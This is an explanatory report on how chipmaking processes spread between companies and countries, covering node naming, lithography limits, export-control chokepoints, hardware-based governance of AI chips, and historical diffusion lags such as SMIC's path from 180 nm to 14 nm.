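# How chipmaking technology spreads and how long semiconductor chokepoints last

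## What are process nodes, chip chokepoints and hardware enforcement?

Semiconductor manufacturers build electronic circuits on slices of silicon. Three companies, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States, make the most advanced logic chips, and all three depend on a small group of toolmakers in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Many more companies make older kinds of chips, because processes that began at a few firms later spread to others. Governments use the concentration in advanced chipmaking as a policy tool. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Some AI safety researchers would go further and have chipmakers build safety rules into the hardware. Both policies become less effective as other companies catch up. It is hard to discuss how soon that will happen without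 defining terms, because people who argue about whether China "has" 7 nm or 5 nm technology often mean different things.

### How a fab makes a chip

Production starts with a cylinder of very pure silicon, which a supplier slices into polished discs called wafers, most often 300 mm across. The chip factory, or fab, then builds the circuit on the wafer one layer at a time. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes how each layer is made. One machine deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. Another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. A lithography machine shines light through a mask carrying that layer's pattern, and its optics shrink the image onto the resist. Developing washes away part of the resist, etching cuts the film underneath into shape, and on some layers a beam of ions changes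 how well the silicon conducts. Then the fab strips off the remaining resist and starts the next layer.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to *How microchips are made* by ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography. Each layer has to line up with those beneath it to within nanometres, an alignment that engineers call overlay. Turning a bare wafer into finished chips can take up to six months.

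Chipmaking takes more than machines. *Semiconductors* (2026), from the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, points out that each process takes substantial expertise to run and that making them all work together takes more. The usual measure of success is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. As an idealised example, suppose a chip goes through 500 steps, each of which can independently ruin it. If each step leaves 99.9% of the chips intact, about 61% work at the end. If each step leaves 99% intact, fewer than 1% do. Real defects don't follow this simple model, but a newcomer with the same machines as the leader and slightly worse control at every step could still end up with very little to sell.

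Much of a fab's know-how therefore consists of settings. Engineers look for the process window, the range of conditions within which chips still meet their specification, and use measuring tools to feed corrections back to the lithography machine during production. They also have to keep the air clean. ASML gives the usual standard as no more than 10 particles between 100 and 200 nm across per cubic metre of air, compared with about 10,000 dust particles per cubic metre in a modern hospital.

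### Lithography and the limits of light

Lithography sets how small the features on a chip can be. The governing formula, the Rayleigh criterion, appears in ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025:

$$CD = k_1 \cdot \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here $CD$ is the smallest feature the machine can print, $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, and $NA$, the numerical aperture, describes how well the optics gather and focus that light. The factor $k_1$ covers everything else that engineers can tune. For dense lines printed in one exposure, $k_1$ cannot fall below 0.25.

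Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines mostly use light of 248 or 193 nm. The most advanced kind, immersion DUV, holds a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to about 1.35. With 193 nm light and that aperture, the formula gives a minimum width of roughly 36 nm for a single line, so lines can repeat about every 71 nm at best. A fab can make finer patterns by multipatterning, which builds one layer from several coarser, interleaved patterns. This requires more masks and steps, and creates more chances to lose yield.

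Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and the same formula gives the standard model a resolution limit of about 10 nm. One EUV exposure can replace several DUV ones. Fabs that own EUV machines still print most layers with DUV and save EUV for the finest. A fab without EUV can also print fine features, but at a higher cost, and much of the argument over export controls is about how much higher.

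### What a node name measures

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* that the number in a node's name once stood for two dimensions that happened to be nearly equal. These were the gate length, which is the distance current crosses inside a transistor, and the metal half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. Each generation shrank both by about 30%, so the same circuit fit into about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5).

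In the mid-1990s, gate length and half-pitch began to diverge. Chipmakers shrank the gate faster than other features to gain speed, so the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. Current leakage then kept them from shrinking the gate much further, so they changed the shape of the transistor instead. Intel's 22 nm node of 2011 had 26 nm gates and a 40 nm half-pitch. By then the node name didn't match any important dimension on the chip, but companies kept giving new nodes smaller numbers. They also numbered their nodes differently. Wong and Plummer's *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* puts Intel's 10 nm process roughly level with the 7 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

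Engineers compare chipmakers using other numbers. The contacted gate pitch is the minimum distance from one transistor's gate to the next, and the metal pitch is the minimum distance between neighbouring wires. Multiplying them gives a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor can occupy. An industry roadmap gave 5 nm chips a gate pitch of 48 nm and a metal pitch of 36 nm. Engineers summarise the result as transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre.

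Either pitch can mislead when quoted alone. SMIC, China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips designed by others), produces the Kirin 9030 phone processor for Huawei on a process called N+3. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, measured its metal pitch at 32.5 nm, tighter than the 36 nm in the chips Intel now ships on 18A, its newest process. By the formula above, two interleaved DUV exposures can reach only about 36 nm, so SMIC must be going beyond double patterning on that layer. But N+3 packs in far fewer transistors than 18A. Its density is 38% behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. Notebookcheck reported the teardown's estimates as about 113 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 108 million for TSMC's N6, an improved version of its 7 nm process. TechInsights' *SMIC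 N+3 Confirmed* also puts N+3 well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. It is therefore much more accurate to call N+3 about level with TSMC's 6 nm process than to call it ahead of Intel.

Density is an imperfect measure too. Memory cells pack more tightly than logic, so a density figure depends on which circuits the analyst counts. It also leaves out speed, power consumption and yield, which is the share of chips that work. Yield is probably the worst omission for studying how processes spread, and nobody can determine it from a teardown of one phone.

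Node names are still useful as rough labels for generations. The leading edge, the most advanced process in volume production, is now the 2 nm class. Intel and Samsung had 2 nm chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), and TSMC earned its first 2 nm revenue in the second quarter. Mature nodes are usually defined as those of 28 nm and above. Chips made on them go into cars, cameras, displays and power supplies, and many of these nodes are specialised processes that took their own development work. In 2019, nodes below 10 nm made up less than 5% of the world's manufacturing capacity, according to Wong and Plummer.

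### Chokepoints and leverage

A chokepoint is a supply chain step with so few suppliers that whoever governs them can deny others access to it. Many steps in chipmaking may qualify. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* collects market shares from a Georgetown University database. The data date from around 2021, so the percentages will have changed.

| Tool or input | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
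| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML; Nikon (Japan) | 91%; 9% |
| Machines that coat and develop resist | Screen and Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 96% |
| Advanced masks | Japan; United States; Taiwan | 53%; 40%; 7% |
| Plasma deposition | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US) | 91% |
| Etching of conductors | US firms; Japanese firms | 84%; 16% |
| Chip-design software | US firms | 96% |

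More recent figures show even tighter concentration in some markets. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) gives ASML an estimated 98.7% of the immersion lithography market. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the foundry market at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for Samsung and 5% for SMIC.

Whether a supplier is a chokepoint depends on how long buyers would need to replace it, and market share is only a rough guide to that. Japan supplies 88% of the robots that handle wafers, but these are fairly simple machines and five other economies already make some. American firms hold nearly all of the market for design software, but software is far easier to copy and move than a machine the size of a bus.

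The table also shows that no single government controls the whole supply chain. The Netherlands controls EUV, but a ban on immersion machines also needs Japan's cooperation. Today's controls extend below the leading edge, because immersion machines need an export licence and can also make 28 nm chips. Chinese chipmakers still buy large numbers of less advanced DUV machines. A frontier-only chokepoint would be narrower, covering only leading-edge production.

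Leverage is what a controlling state can make others do by threatening to cut off supply. The cost of carrying out the threat limits that leverage. China accounted for roughly 16% of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026, even though it was barred from buying the most advanced machines, so a full cut-off would hurt the Dutch company too. The target can also retaliate using chokepoints of its own. In 2025 China restricted exports of certain rare earth elements, some of which go into the magnets in ASML's machines, then suspended the restrictions for a year as part of a trade agreement with the United States. Estimating how fast leverage declines once a rival supplier appears requires a model.

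### Four meanings of "having" a node

A process can reach a country in at least four senses. The weakest is demonstration, meaning that someone there has made a working chip. SMIC was at about this point below 10 nm in 2022. According to Wong and Plummer it had made almost nothing commercially at that level, apart from a cryptocurrency-mining chip in which outside analysts saw some features of a sub-10 nm process. (SMIC's customer did sell the chip, so the boundary with the next stage is not sharp. Mining chips are small and repetitive, which makes poor yield easier to live with.)

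The Kirin 9030 meets the harder test of volume production, because Huawei uses the chip in a phone it sells to the public and needs a steady supply.

A process is in commodity supply when several competing makers offer it, so a customer refused by one can go to another. For the 28 nm generation, WikiChip's *Technology Node* lists makers including TSMC, Samsung, UMC and GlobalFoundries. Competition does not guarantee spare capacity. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (September 2026) described tight supply and possible price rises at some mature nodes.

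Independent supply means production without tools or materials from the controlling countries, and the examples here only approximate it. The Chinese toolmaker SMEE had a dry DUV machine for the 90 nm class in mass production by May 2025. In November 2026 it claimed that more than 90% of the key components in its lithography systems for wafer production came from China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Up to a tenth of those components may therefore still be foreign, and a fab needs dozens of other kinds of tool. China is further from independent supply in immersion DUV. Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* reported in July 2026 that a state-owned company had begun making such machines, about five for the year. Tom's Hardware adds that many critical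 parts still come from Japan.

So in late 2026, China "has 7 nm" in the sense that it has demonstrated the process and uses it for volume production, but it does not have independent supply. A country can also reach these stages out of order. For example, one state-backed fab using only domestic tools would provide independent supply without any competition at home.

The same ambiguity affects every figure for the diffusion lag, which is the number of years between a process's first volume production anywhere and a stated later stage elsewhere. WikiChip dates the 7 nm generation to 2018, and by mid-2022 analysts had found that SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips. The lag was about four years if the later stage is shipping chips, but if it is independent supply, the lag has reached eight years and is still growing.

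### Hardware enforcement

Hardware enforcement means building rules into chips so that they block, limit or report certain uses. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting what AI hardware does. In one design, each chip has an allowance of computation that runs down with use, and the chip checks for a valid licence before it continues. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes chips that work only if they can prove their location. A more ambitious idea is hardware that runs only programs with a machine-checked proof of safety. Ansari finds that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are also the least mature. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), however, argues that the hard part is getting companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and AMD to take part. A government can order firms on its own territory to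 include such rules. It also needs leverage over foreign chipmakers or their tool suppliers, because buyers can avoid the rules if they can get a comparable chip without them.

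## How long did earlier chip processes take to spread?

How long hardware rules can hold depends partly on how quickly chipmaking processes spread to new makers. One estimate is that each node becomes commodity technology one to two decades after its introduction. For the nodes between 180 nm and 14 nm, that is much too long if "commodity" means that several foundries sell the process, which probably took five years at most. If it means that a country can make the chips without foreign tools, the estimate is too short or at best unproven, because China has yet to show that it can do this even at 90 nm, a process that dates from 2003.

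### The first international lags

In 1971 John Tilton published *International Diffusion of Technology*, a study of how semiconductor technology spread between countries. Earlier work had mostly followed the spread of innovations within the United States, and McNicol (1974), in *Book Reviews*, considered the attention to national borders the main novelty of Tilton's book.

Lake (1976), in *Transnational Activity and Market Entry in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured the lags, drawing partly on Tilton. He recorded when each company began selling each of about 20 innovations in Britain, excluding trial offers and very limited sales. Most of the innovations were new kinds of transistor, diode or integrated circuit. On average, an innovation reached the British market 1.4 years after its first sale in America, and half of the companies that would eventually sell it in Britain were doing so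 by 3.2 years.

Lake fitted a lognormal curve to the entry dates, which means that the logarithm of each company's lag follows a bell curve. With his average values, the share of eventual sellers that had entered after $t$ years is

$$F(t) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - 1.17}{0.67}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 74% after five years and 95% after ten. The curve only covers companies that did enter at some point, so it can't tell us how many tried and failed.

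These lags did not shrink as the industry matured. The first three British-based companies took an average of 2.1 years to bring out the innovations of 1950–58, 2.0 years for those of 1959–63 and 2.8 years for those of 1964–68. Britain imitated American products quickly but did not gain a strong industry of its own, and the number of independent, wholly British-owned manufacturers fell from twelve to three.

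*Breakthrough Technologies* (Hoeren, Guadagno and Wunsch-Vincent, 2015) describes Japanese companies making transistors under American licences in the early 1950s. By the end of that decade, less than ten years after commercial production began in 1951, Japan made more transistors than any other country.

These figures show that lags of a few years were normal from the start, at least between friendly countries that licensed technology to each other. They don't apply directly to modern nodes, because Lake's main averages include imports and sales by American subsidiaries as well as British production, and a 1950s transistor line cost far less than a modern fab.

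### Six nodes from 180 nm to 14 nm

The table below gives a rough chronology for later processes, based on company statements and filings. It uses SMIC to measure China's lag because SMIC was the first foundry in mainland China to offer every node in the table, according to its *首次公開發行人民幣普通股（A 股）股票並在科創板上市招股意向書附錄（一）* (2020), an appendix to its share prospectus. Asterisks mark inferences, and "by" marks a latest possible date.

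| Node | First volume production | Second maker | Fifth maker | SMIC volume production | Three foundries selling it | Lag to SMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1998–99 | 1998–99 | Unknown | 2002* | By 2002* | 3–4 years |
| 130 nm | 2001 | By 2002 | Unknown | 2003* | By 2003* | 2 years |
| 90 nm | 2003 | By 2004 | About 2004* | 2006 | By 2006* | 3 years |
| 65 nm | 2005 | By 2006 | Unknown | 2009 | By 2009 | 4 years |
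| 28 nm | 2011 | By 2014 | By 2015* | 2015 | By 2014 | 4 years |
| 14/16 nm | 2014 | By 2015 | By 2019 | 2019 | By 2019 | 5 years |

Most of the starting years come from WikiChip. For 28 nm, the table uses TSMC's volume ramp. For 180 nm, it uses the IBM and Intel launches, which James's *A Trip Down TSMC Memory Lane* dates to 1998–99. James also provides the dates for TSMC's volume production at 130 and 90 nm, and TSMC provides its dates for 65 nm.

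SMIC's years come from a milestone chart in its *Corporate Social Responsibility Report*. The first two rows are inferred from the chart's dates for SMIC's first mass production with aluminium wires (2002) and copper wires (2003). TSMC switched from aluminium to copper at around 150 and 130 nm, so those dates probably correspond to SMIC's 180 and 130 nm processes. The 2002 date could be slightly early. SMIC had finished trial production at 180 nm by then, according to Wang and Lee's *SMIC completes trial production on 0.18-micron process*, but in August 2002 it was still assembling the library of ready-made circuit blocks that customers would need (Semiconductor Business News, *China's SMIC adds IP for 0.18-micron foundry push*, 2002).

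The fifth maker's start date is the hardest to establish. WikiChip lists 27 companies at 180 nm and 14 at 65 nm but doesn't give their start years. James's account of 90 nm transistor designs from around 2004 names Intel, TSMC, IBM, AMD, Fujitsu and Texas Instruments, but doesn't date volume production at most of them. The 14 nm entry is firmer because five other foundries already had comparable technology when SMIC was preparing its process in 2019, according to AnandTech's *SMIC*.

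The column for three foundries depends on UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, having reached each node before SMIC. James's account supports this at 65 nm, where Texas Instruments had the same phone processor made in its own fab, at UMC and at TSMC. At the three oldest nodes, UMC's lead is an assumption, though a fairly safe one.

No lag in the table is longer than five years, half the lower end of the one-to-two-decade range. SMIC usually entered markets that already had several sellers, so the lags to commodity supply are probably shorter than its entry dates suggest.

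The lags grew from between two and four years at the three oldest nodes to four or five years at the three newest. This is weak evidence for a trend, because there are only six data points and each could be off by a year. SMIC's founding date also distorts the early figures. The company was founded in April 2000, after 180 nm chips were on the market, so most of the first lag is the time it took to set up the company and build a fab.

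A follower can also catch up with the leaders. Around 1997, when TSMC began production at 350 nm, it was two years behind the industry's roadmap, and according to its former research head, it couldn't get papers accepted at the main technical conferences. James judges that TSMC was about level with the other leading manufacturers by the 180 nm node.

### Choosing when to start the clock

A company can announce a new process several times, and each announcement gives a different lag. TSMC says it began risk production at 16 nm, making early wafers before the process was fully qualified, in 2013. It delivered the first fully functional customer chip in 2014. SMIC's *首次公开发行人民币普通股（A 股）股票并在科创板上市招股意向书* (2020), the prospectus for its Shanghai listing, dates the industry leader's volume production to 2015. Measured from these three dates, SMIC's 14 nm lag is six, five or four years.

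The finishing date is also somewhat uncertain. DIGITIMES's *SMIC scaling up 14nm chip output* puts the start of SMIC's volume production in the third quarter of 2019, while the prospectus puts it in the fourth. The difference may only reflect the time between starting wafers and selling chips. SMIC told investors that mass production had begun and that revenue would follow in the fourth quarter, according to AnandTech's *SMIC Begins Volume Production of 14 nm FinFET Chips*.

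Volume production is a better marker than qualification, because processes that pass every test in development can still fail in the fab. James recounts how TSMC chose a new insulating material for its 180 nm wiring. It met all the reliability criteria, but problems appeared in volume production, and engineers worked through Christmas and Chinese New Year to switch back to the old material.

The lag is longer when measured by transistor technology instead of node name. Intel introduced high-k metal gates, which replace the silicon in a transistor's gate with metal and use an insulator that leaks less current, in its 45 nm process in 2007. China's SMIC began producing 28 nm chips with this kind of gate ten years later, in 2017, though it had already sold a simpler 28 nm process. The next major change was the FinFET, a transistor whose channel stands up from the wafer like a fin so that the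 gate can control it from several sides. Intel introduced FinFETs at 22 nm in 2011, and SMIC first made them in volume eight years later, in 2019. By this measure, the lag between the first maker and China is at or near the claimed decade.

### The 28 nm node, stage by stage

The 28 nm process is well documented and old enough to have gone through most of the stages of spreading. TSMC began supplying 28 nm wafers in volume in 2011. In the fourth quarter of 2013, the process brought in about a third of TSMC's sales, according to Electronics360, or roughly $1.6 billion.

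SMIC was then at the demonstration stage. At the end of 2013 it launched its first shared 28 nm test run, in which several customers put trial designs on the same wafer. In mid-2014 it agreed to work with Qualcomm, an American designer of phone chips, and that December SMIC (2014) announced that it had made Qualcomm's Snapdragon 410 phone processor.

In May 2015, after SMIC had made a working commercial chip, an executive told investors that it was still too early to predict the year's revenue from 28 nm (Patterson, 2015, *SMIC Mum on 28nm Revenue Prospect in 2015*). By August, mainstream smartphones contained SMIC's 28 nm chips, according to *SMIC's 28nm Process Puts the Pressure on UMC* (Electronics360, 2015). That puts SMIC's volume production four years after TSMC's.

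The date when 28 nm became a commodity depends on the test. In early 2014 TSMC, UMC and SMIC were all offering 28 nm processes, which meets the basic definition of commodity supply. A stricter test requires enough competition to push prices down, and 28 nm met it by 2017–19. SMIC wrote in its prospectus that foundries around the world had built too much 28 nm capacity. Its 28 nm revenue fell by half over those years, from 1.63 billion yuan to 0.81 billion, and its gross margin on the process was negative throughout. It moved some general-purpose equipment from 28 nm to more profitable processes.

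SMIC's 28 nm business remained far smaller than TSMC's in those years. Its 28 nm revenue in all of 2017 was about $240 million, less than a sixth of TSMC's 28 nm revenue in a single quarter of 2013. A latecomer can therefore reach a node within a few years but have little commercial reason to expand, because the early makers have already taken most of the profit. A government that wants domestic supply may pay for the expansion anyway, so poor margins do not reliably prevent it.

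China has barely begun to produce its own immersion DUV machines, which fabs use for the finest layers at 28 nm. The lag in independent supply has already reached 15 years.

| Stage of spread at 28 nm | Event | Date | Years after TSMC's volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration in China | SMIC's shared test run; first Qualcomm processors | End of 2013; December 2014 | 2–3 |
| Commodity supply, loose test | Three foundries offer the process | Early 2014 | 3 |
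| Volume production in China | SMIC chips in mainstream phones | August 2015 | 4 |
| Commodity supply, strict test | Worldwide overcapacity | 2017–19 | 6–8 |
| Independent supply in China | Not reached by late 2026 | – | More than 15 |

The lag for 28 nm depends on which row of this table is used. The one-to-two-decade estimate doesn't fit any of the first four rows. It could still prove right for independent supply, but only if China replaces the remaining foreign tools and materials by 2031. The older nodes give some reason to doubt that it will, since SMEE's 90 nm-class lithography machine came about two decades after the 90 nm node, and a fab needs many other tools.

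Output can also be very low when volume production begins. SMIC's Shanghai line for 14 nm and below had a capacity of 3,000 wafers a month in 2019, about 1.5% of the company's total capacity after adjusting for wafer size. The process contributed 0.29% of SMIC's revenue that year, although it had only been selling for one quarter. The five-year lag to this level of output is useful for judging what SMIC's engineers could do, but much less useful for judging whether China could have replaced its imports of 14 nm chips.

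### What the dates leave out

The choice of SMIC makes the lags look short. SMIC is the most successful foundry in a very large market, and the table would omit any company that tried to make 65 nm chips but never reached production, as well as any country with no serious entrant. Russia and India, for example, are much further behind. The table shows how long a well-funded follower took when it succeeded, which is reasonable if the concern is China but a poor guide to how long an average country would take.

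SMIC is also only loosely "Chinese-owned". It is registered in the Cayman Islands and, according to its prospectus, has no controlling shareholder. Chinese state-backed investors held the two largest stakes at the end of 2019, at 17% and 16%, but the first of them did not buy in until 2008, after SMIC had reached 90 nm. How long a process took to reach China also depends on whether foreign-owned fabs there count. In about 2019 the research firm IC Insights found that foreign companies owned all of China's capacity below 28 nm, as eeNews Analog reported in *Sub-28nm processes make up half of global chip production*. These companies were Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and TSMC, and much of what such fabs make is memory. A process can therefore run in a country for some time before a local company masters it.

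Recent nodes are too new to test the upper end of the estimate. Of the six in the table, only 180, 130, 90 and 65 nm are more than 20 years old, and 14 nm is only 12. Averaging only the completed cases would exclude the slowest ones and make the average too low. Independent supply at 28 nm should therefore count as "more than 15 years" rather than be left out, because it is the longest lag in the record.

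Commercial databases of fabs would seem to be the obvious way to fill the gaps in the table, but they disagree about basic facts. In OECD's *The chip landscape*, the organisation compares two of them with what companies publish about themselves. One comes from SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment and materials suppliers, and the other from TechInsights. For Samsung's foundry business, the three lists look like this:

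| Source | Logic nodes in production (nm) |
|---|---|
| Samsung's website | 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 14, 28, 70, 90, 130, 180 |
| SEMI | 3, 8, 9, 11, 28 |
| TechInsights | 3, 5, 10, 14, 20, 28, 40, 65 |

Only 3 nm and 28 nm appear on all three. The database editions are about a year apart, too little time to explain differences this large, especially at old nodes. Part of the problem is that SEMI records one feature size for each fab, often the smallest it can make. A fab that mostly produces 90 nm chips and has a small 40 nm line may be listed as a 40 nm fab. This overstates advanced capacity and can overstate how far a node has spread.

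For China the error probably runs the other way. The OECD thinks actual Chinese capacity is likely to be higher than its estimates, because Chinese companies have little incentive to disclose their capabilities while other governments are worried about excess capacity in older chips. Some databases have added Chinese fabs only after journalists reported on them. The dates in the table avoid this problem because they come from companies' own announcements and filings, but SMIC was raising money from investors and had reasons to announce milestones early.

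Two foundries at the same node may not be substitutes. The OECD gives the example of a company that needs a second supplier for a power-management chip made on a specialised 40 nm process. Another foundry's 40 nm process for radio chips would be of little use to it. The databases don't consistently record these variants, so a customer could find that none of the three sellers listed at 28 nm is an alternative, even if all three would suit another customer.

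The main reason for caution in using these lags to predict the future is that SMIC reached every node in the table while it could buy most of the foreign tools it needed. SMIC warned in its 2020 prospectus that few suppliers could provide some of its important materials and core machines, that most of them were outside China, and that new American rules might restrict what it could make for certain customers. Abt reported in *SMIC's Next Generation Process* that SMIC later made 7 nm features, so tighter controls did not stop it at 14 nm. But the lags of two to five years describe how fast a process spread when toolmakers were free to sell their machines.

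## How do tools, know-how and engineers carry a process to new makers?

SMIC reached each node from 180 nm to 14 nm two to five years after the first maker. It could move that quickly because it didn't have to reinvent the processes. A new maker can buy the same machines as the leader, license a process, hire people who have already run one, and learn from its own production. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the industry's history and found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. A government trying to stop a process from spreading can close some of these channels much more easily than others.

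### Machines that competitors share

Companies such as ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron sell broadly the same machines to competing chipmakers. A machine usually comes with baseline recipes, which are starting values for settings such as temperature, gas flow and timing. The supplier also sends field engineers to install it and help the customer get it working. Those engineers learned some of what they know from earlier customers. Contracts normally stop a supplier from handing one chipmaker's secrets to another, but the supplier can build a general improvement into its next model for every buyer.

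Goldberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which TSMC and ASML improve a production step together and the improvement then reaches other foundries through ASML. They offer this as a possible explanation for patterns in their price data but do not test it. Direct evidence is scarce because neither toolmakers nor chipmakers publish their recipes.

A recent criminal case in Taiwan shows how valuable process information is to a toolmaker. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Prosecutors said that from 2023 to 2025 he repeatedly asked TSMC employees for confidential information to help the subsidiary win more orders for TSMC's advanced processes. The secrets concerned TSMC's 2 nm and 14 nm nodes. In July 2026 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld his ten-year prison sentence, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret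 leak case*. The subsidiary received a suspended sentence and was ordered to pay NT$150 million (about $4.6 million), two-thirds of it to TSMC. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that 2 nm technology had leaked to third parties, so the case doesn't show a toolmaker passing secrets to a rival chipmaker.

After buying the machines, a chipmaker still has to learn to make working chips with them. A new fab costs on the order of $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024), and at first it may produce mostly scrap. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that up to 90% of output can fail when a chip first goes into production, and that the share can later fall below 10%. They cite one estimate that American and Japanese makers of an early memory chip both started in 1978 with yields of about 2%. By 1982 the Japanese makers had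 reached 39% and the Americans 26%.

Even within a single company, moving this knowledge between plants takes work. In the early 1980s, IBM made the same memory chip at plants in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Burlington, Vermont. IBM's engineers wrote that staff regularly compared the causes of yield loss at the two plants, and that yields rose at both as a result. A newcomer with no sister plant can make such comparisons only if it finds a partner.

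### Licences, alliances and consortia

A licence can cover every step in a process, along with the design rules that customers need to use it. Early American policy encouraged such sharing. The US military, which bought 72% of all integrated circuits made in 1965, required its contractors to share technology. Strict antitrust policy also made American technology easier for foreign firms to obtain.

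Goldberg and colleagues describe how governments in East Asia used that openness. In the 1950s Japan's trade ministry decided which companies could license foreign technology and guaranteed the payments. It forced changes in the Japanese side's favour in 40% of the agreements that companies submitted. In South Korea, Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai formed 22 technology alliances with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985, and each bought companies based in the United States. Taiwan's government set up a public pilot plant with the American company RCA, then passed the technology to private firms, including the spin-offs UMC and TSMC.

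All three were American allies during the Cold War, but they still needed willing partners. Japanese companies shared much less with Korean companies than American companies did, because they expected the Koreans to become competitors. China tried similar policies from the 1980s but repeatedly failed to get the partners it wanted. Goldberg and colleagues favour the explanation that, until the 2010s, China's domestic demand for chips was too small for access to its market to give it much bargaining power.

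SMIC did better than this history suggests. In 2007 it licensed a 45 nm process from IBM. In 2015 it formed a 14 nm development company with Huawei, Qualcomm and imec, a Belgian research centre where chipmakers and toolmakers develop processes together. Even with these experienced partners, SMIC took four years to reach volume production at 14 nm.

Established chipmakers use this channel too. IBM developed several generations of its processes with Samsung and other partners, and GlobalFoundries, a US-based foundry with owners in Abu Dhabi, licensed its 14 nm process from Samsung in 2014. A company can also sell its fabs outright. After heavy losses, IBM announced in 2014 that it would transfer its fabs to GlobalFoundries, according to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The US government depended on those fabs for some sensitive chips, and its auditors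 concluded a year later that it had no near-term alternative.

Research consortia spread knowledge before a process is ready for production. The best-known American one is Sematech. *Government as Network Catalyst* (2019) recounts that Congress and industry leaders set it up after Japanese companies took the largest share of the world market in the mid-1980s. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency eventually put in $870 million, and member companies matched it. The American industry recovered, and a 2003 National Academies review gave the consortium part of the credit. But a lot else changed in those years, so it is hard to say how much Sematech contributed.

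Japan had a less formal equivalent of Sematech in the 1970s and early 1980s, when the state-owned telephone company NTT gave other Japanese firms its designs and production technology for two generations of memory chips at little cost. Sematech and NTT both tried to spread knowledge among domestic companies only, which is difficult. Irwin and Klenow's data, discussed below, suggest that knowledge crossed borders about as easily as it moved within them.

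### Engineers who change employers

Liang Mong-song's career is the best-documented case of a senior engineer moving between leading chipmakers. He worked at TSMC for nearly 20 years and was one of the main people behind its FinFET process, according to AppleInsider's *Former TSMC engineer gave secret process technology to Samsung, court rules*. He left in 2009, after TSMC passed him over for a promotion, and began teaching at a South Korean university whose main backer is Samsung. His non-compete agreement expired in February 2011, and he joined Samsung that July as a chief technology officer for research and development.

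TSMC sued him in Taiwan, alleging that he had leaked its trade secrets. It asked the court to stop him from disclosing those secrets, telling Samsung about TSMC's research staff, or working for Samsung in any form until the end of 2015. The first court granted the first two requests but refused the third because his non-compete agreement had expired. An appeal court reversed the refusal, citing the university's ties with Samsung, and the Supreme Court let the ban stand in August 2015. This was the first time a Taiwanese court had barred a former executive from working for a competitor after a non-compete had expired, according to a law firm's summary of the case, TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015).

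By the time the ruling was final, Liang had been at Samsung for four years and the ban had about four months left. In 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC, which began volume production at 14 nm two years later. He probably helped both companies make progress on FinFETs, but Samsung had its own large research organisation, and SMIC had started work on 14 nm with imec and Qualcomm before he arrived. The court rulings don't establish how much difference he made.

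Know-how can also spread through documents. TSMC first sued SMIC in 2003, accusing it of infringing patents and stealing manufacturing technology. SMIC settled in 2005 for $175 million and gained the use of TSMC's patents, according to China Economic Review's *Taiwan semiconductor firm wins legal battle with mainland rival*. TSMC sued again in California in August 2006, alleging that SMIC had broken the settlement, used TSMC's trade secrets in its processes at 130 nm and below, and copied some material, including its typing errors.

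In September 2007 the court found a "significant probability" that TSMC could show SMIC was still using TSMC's information at those nodes. It declined to order SMIC to stop before trial, partly because money could make up for TSMC's lost sales and partly because a mistaken order could have severely damaged SMIC, a much smaller company. Instead, according to TSMC's (2007) summary of the order, the court required SMIC to give TSMC notice before disclosing certain information to partners.

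At the 2009 trial, the jury sided with TSMC on 61 of 65 trade secret claims, according to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*. The companies settled while the jury was still considering damages. SMIC accepted a judgment in TSMC's favour and agreed to pay $200 million on top of the $135 million it had already paid under the earlier settlement, TSMC (2009) announced. It also gave TSMC about 8% of its shares, according to RTTNews' *SMIC settles pending lawsuits with TSMC*.

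SMIC had moved from 130 nm to 65 nm by the year the case ended, although TSMC said the settlement fully protected its secrets. The lawsuits made copying expensive but didn't push SMIC back to an older node. We can't infer from them how many years the copied information saved, because SMIC was buying tools and licences at the same time.

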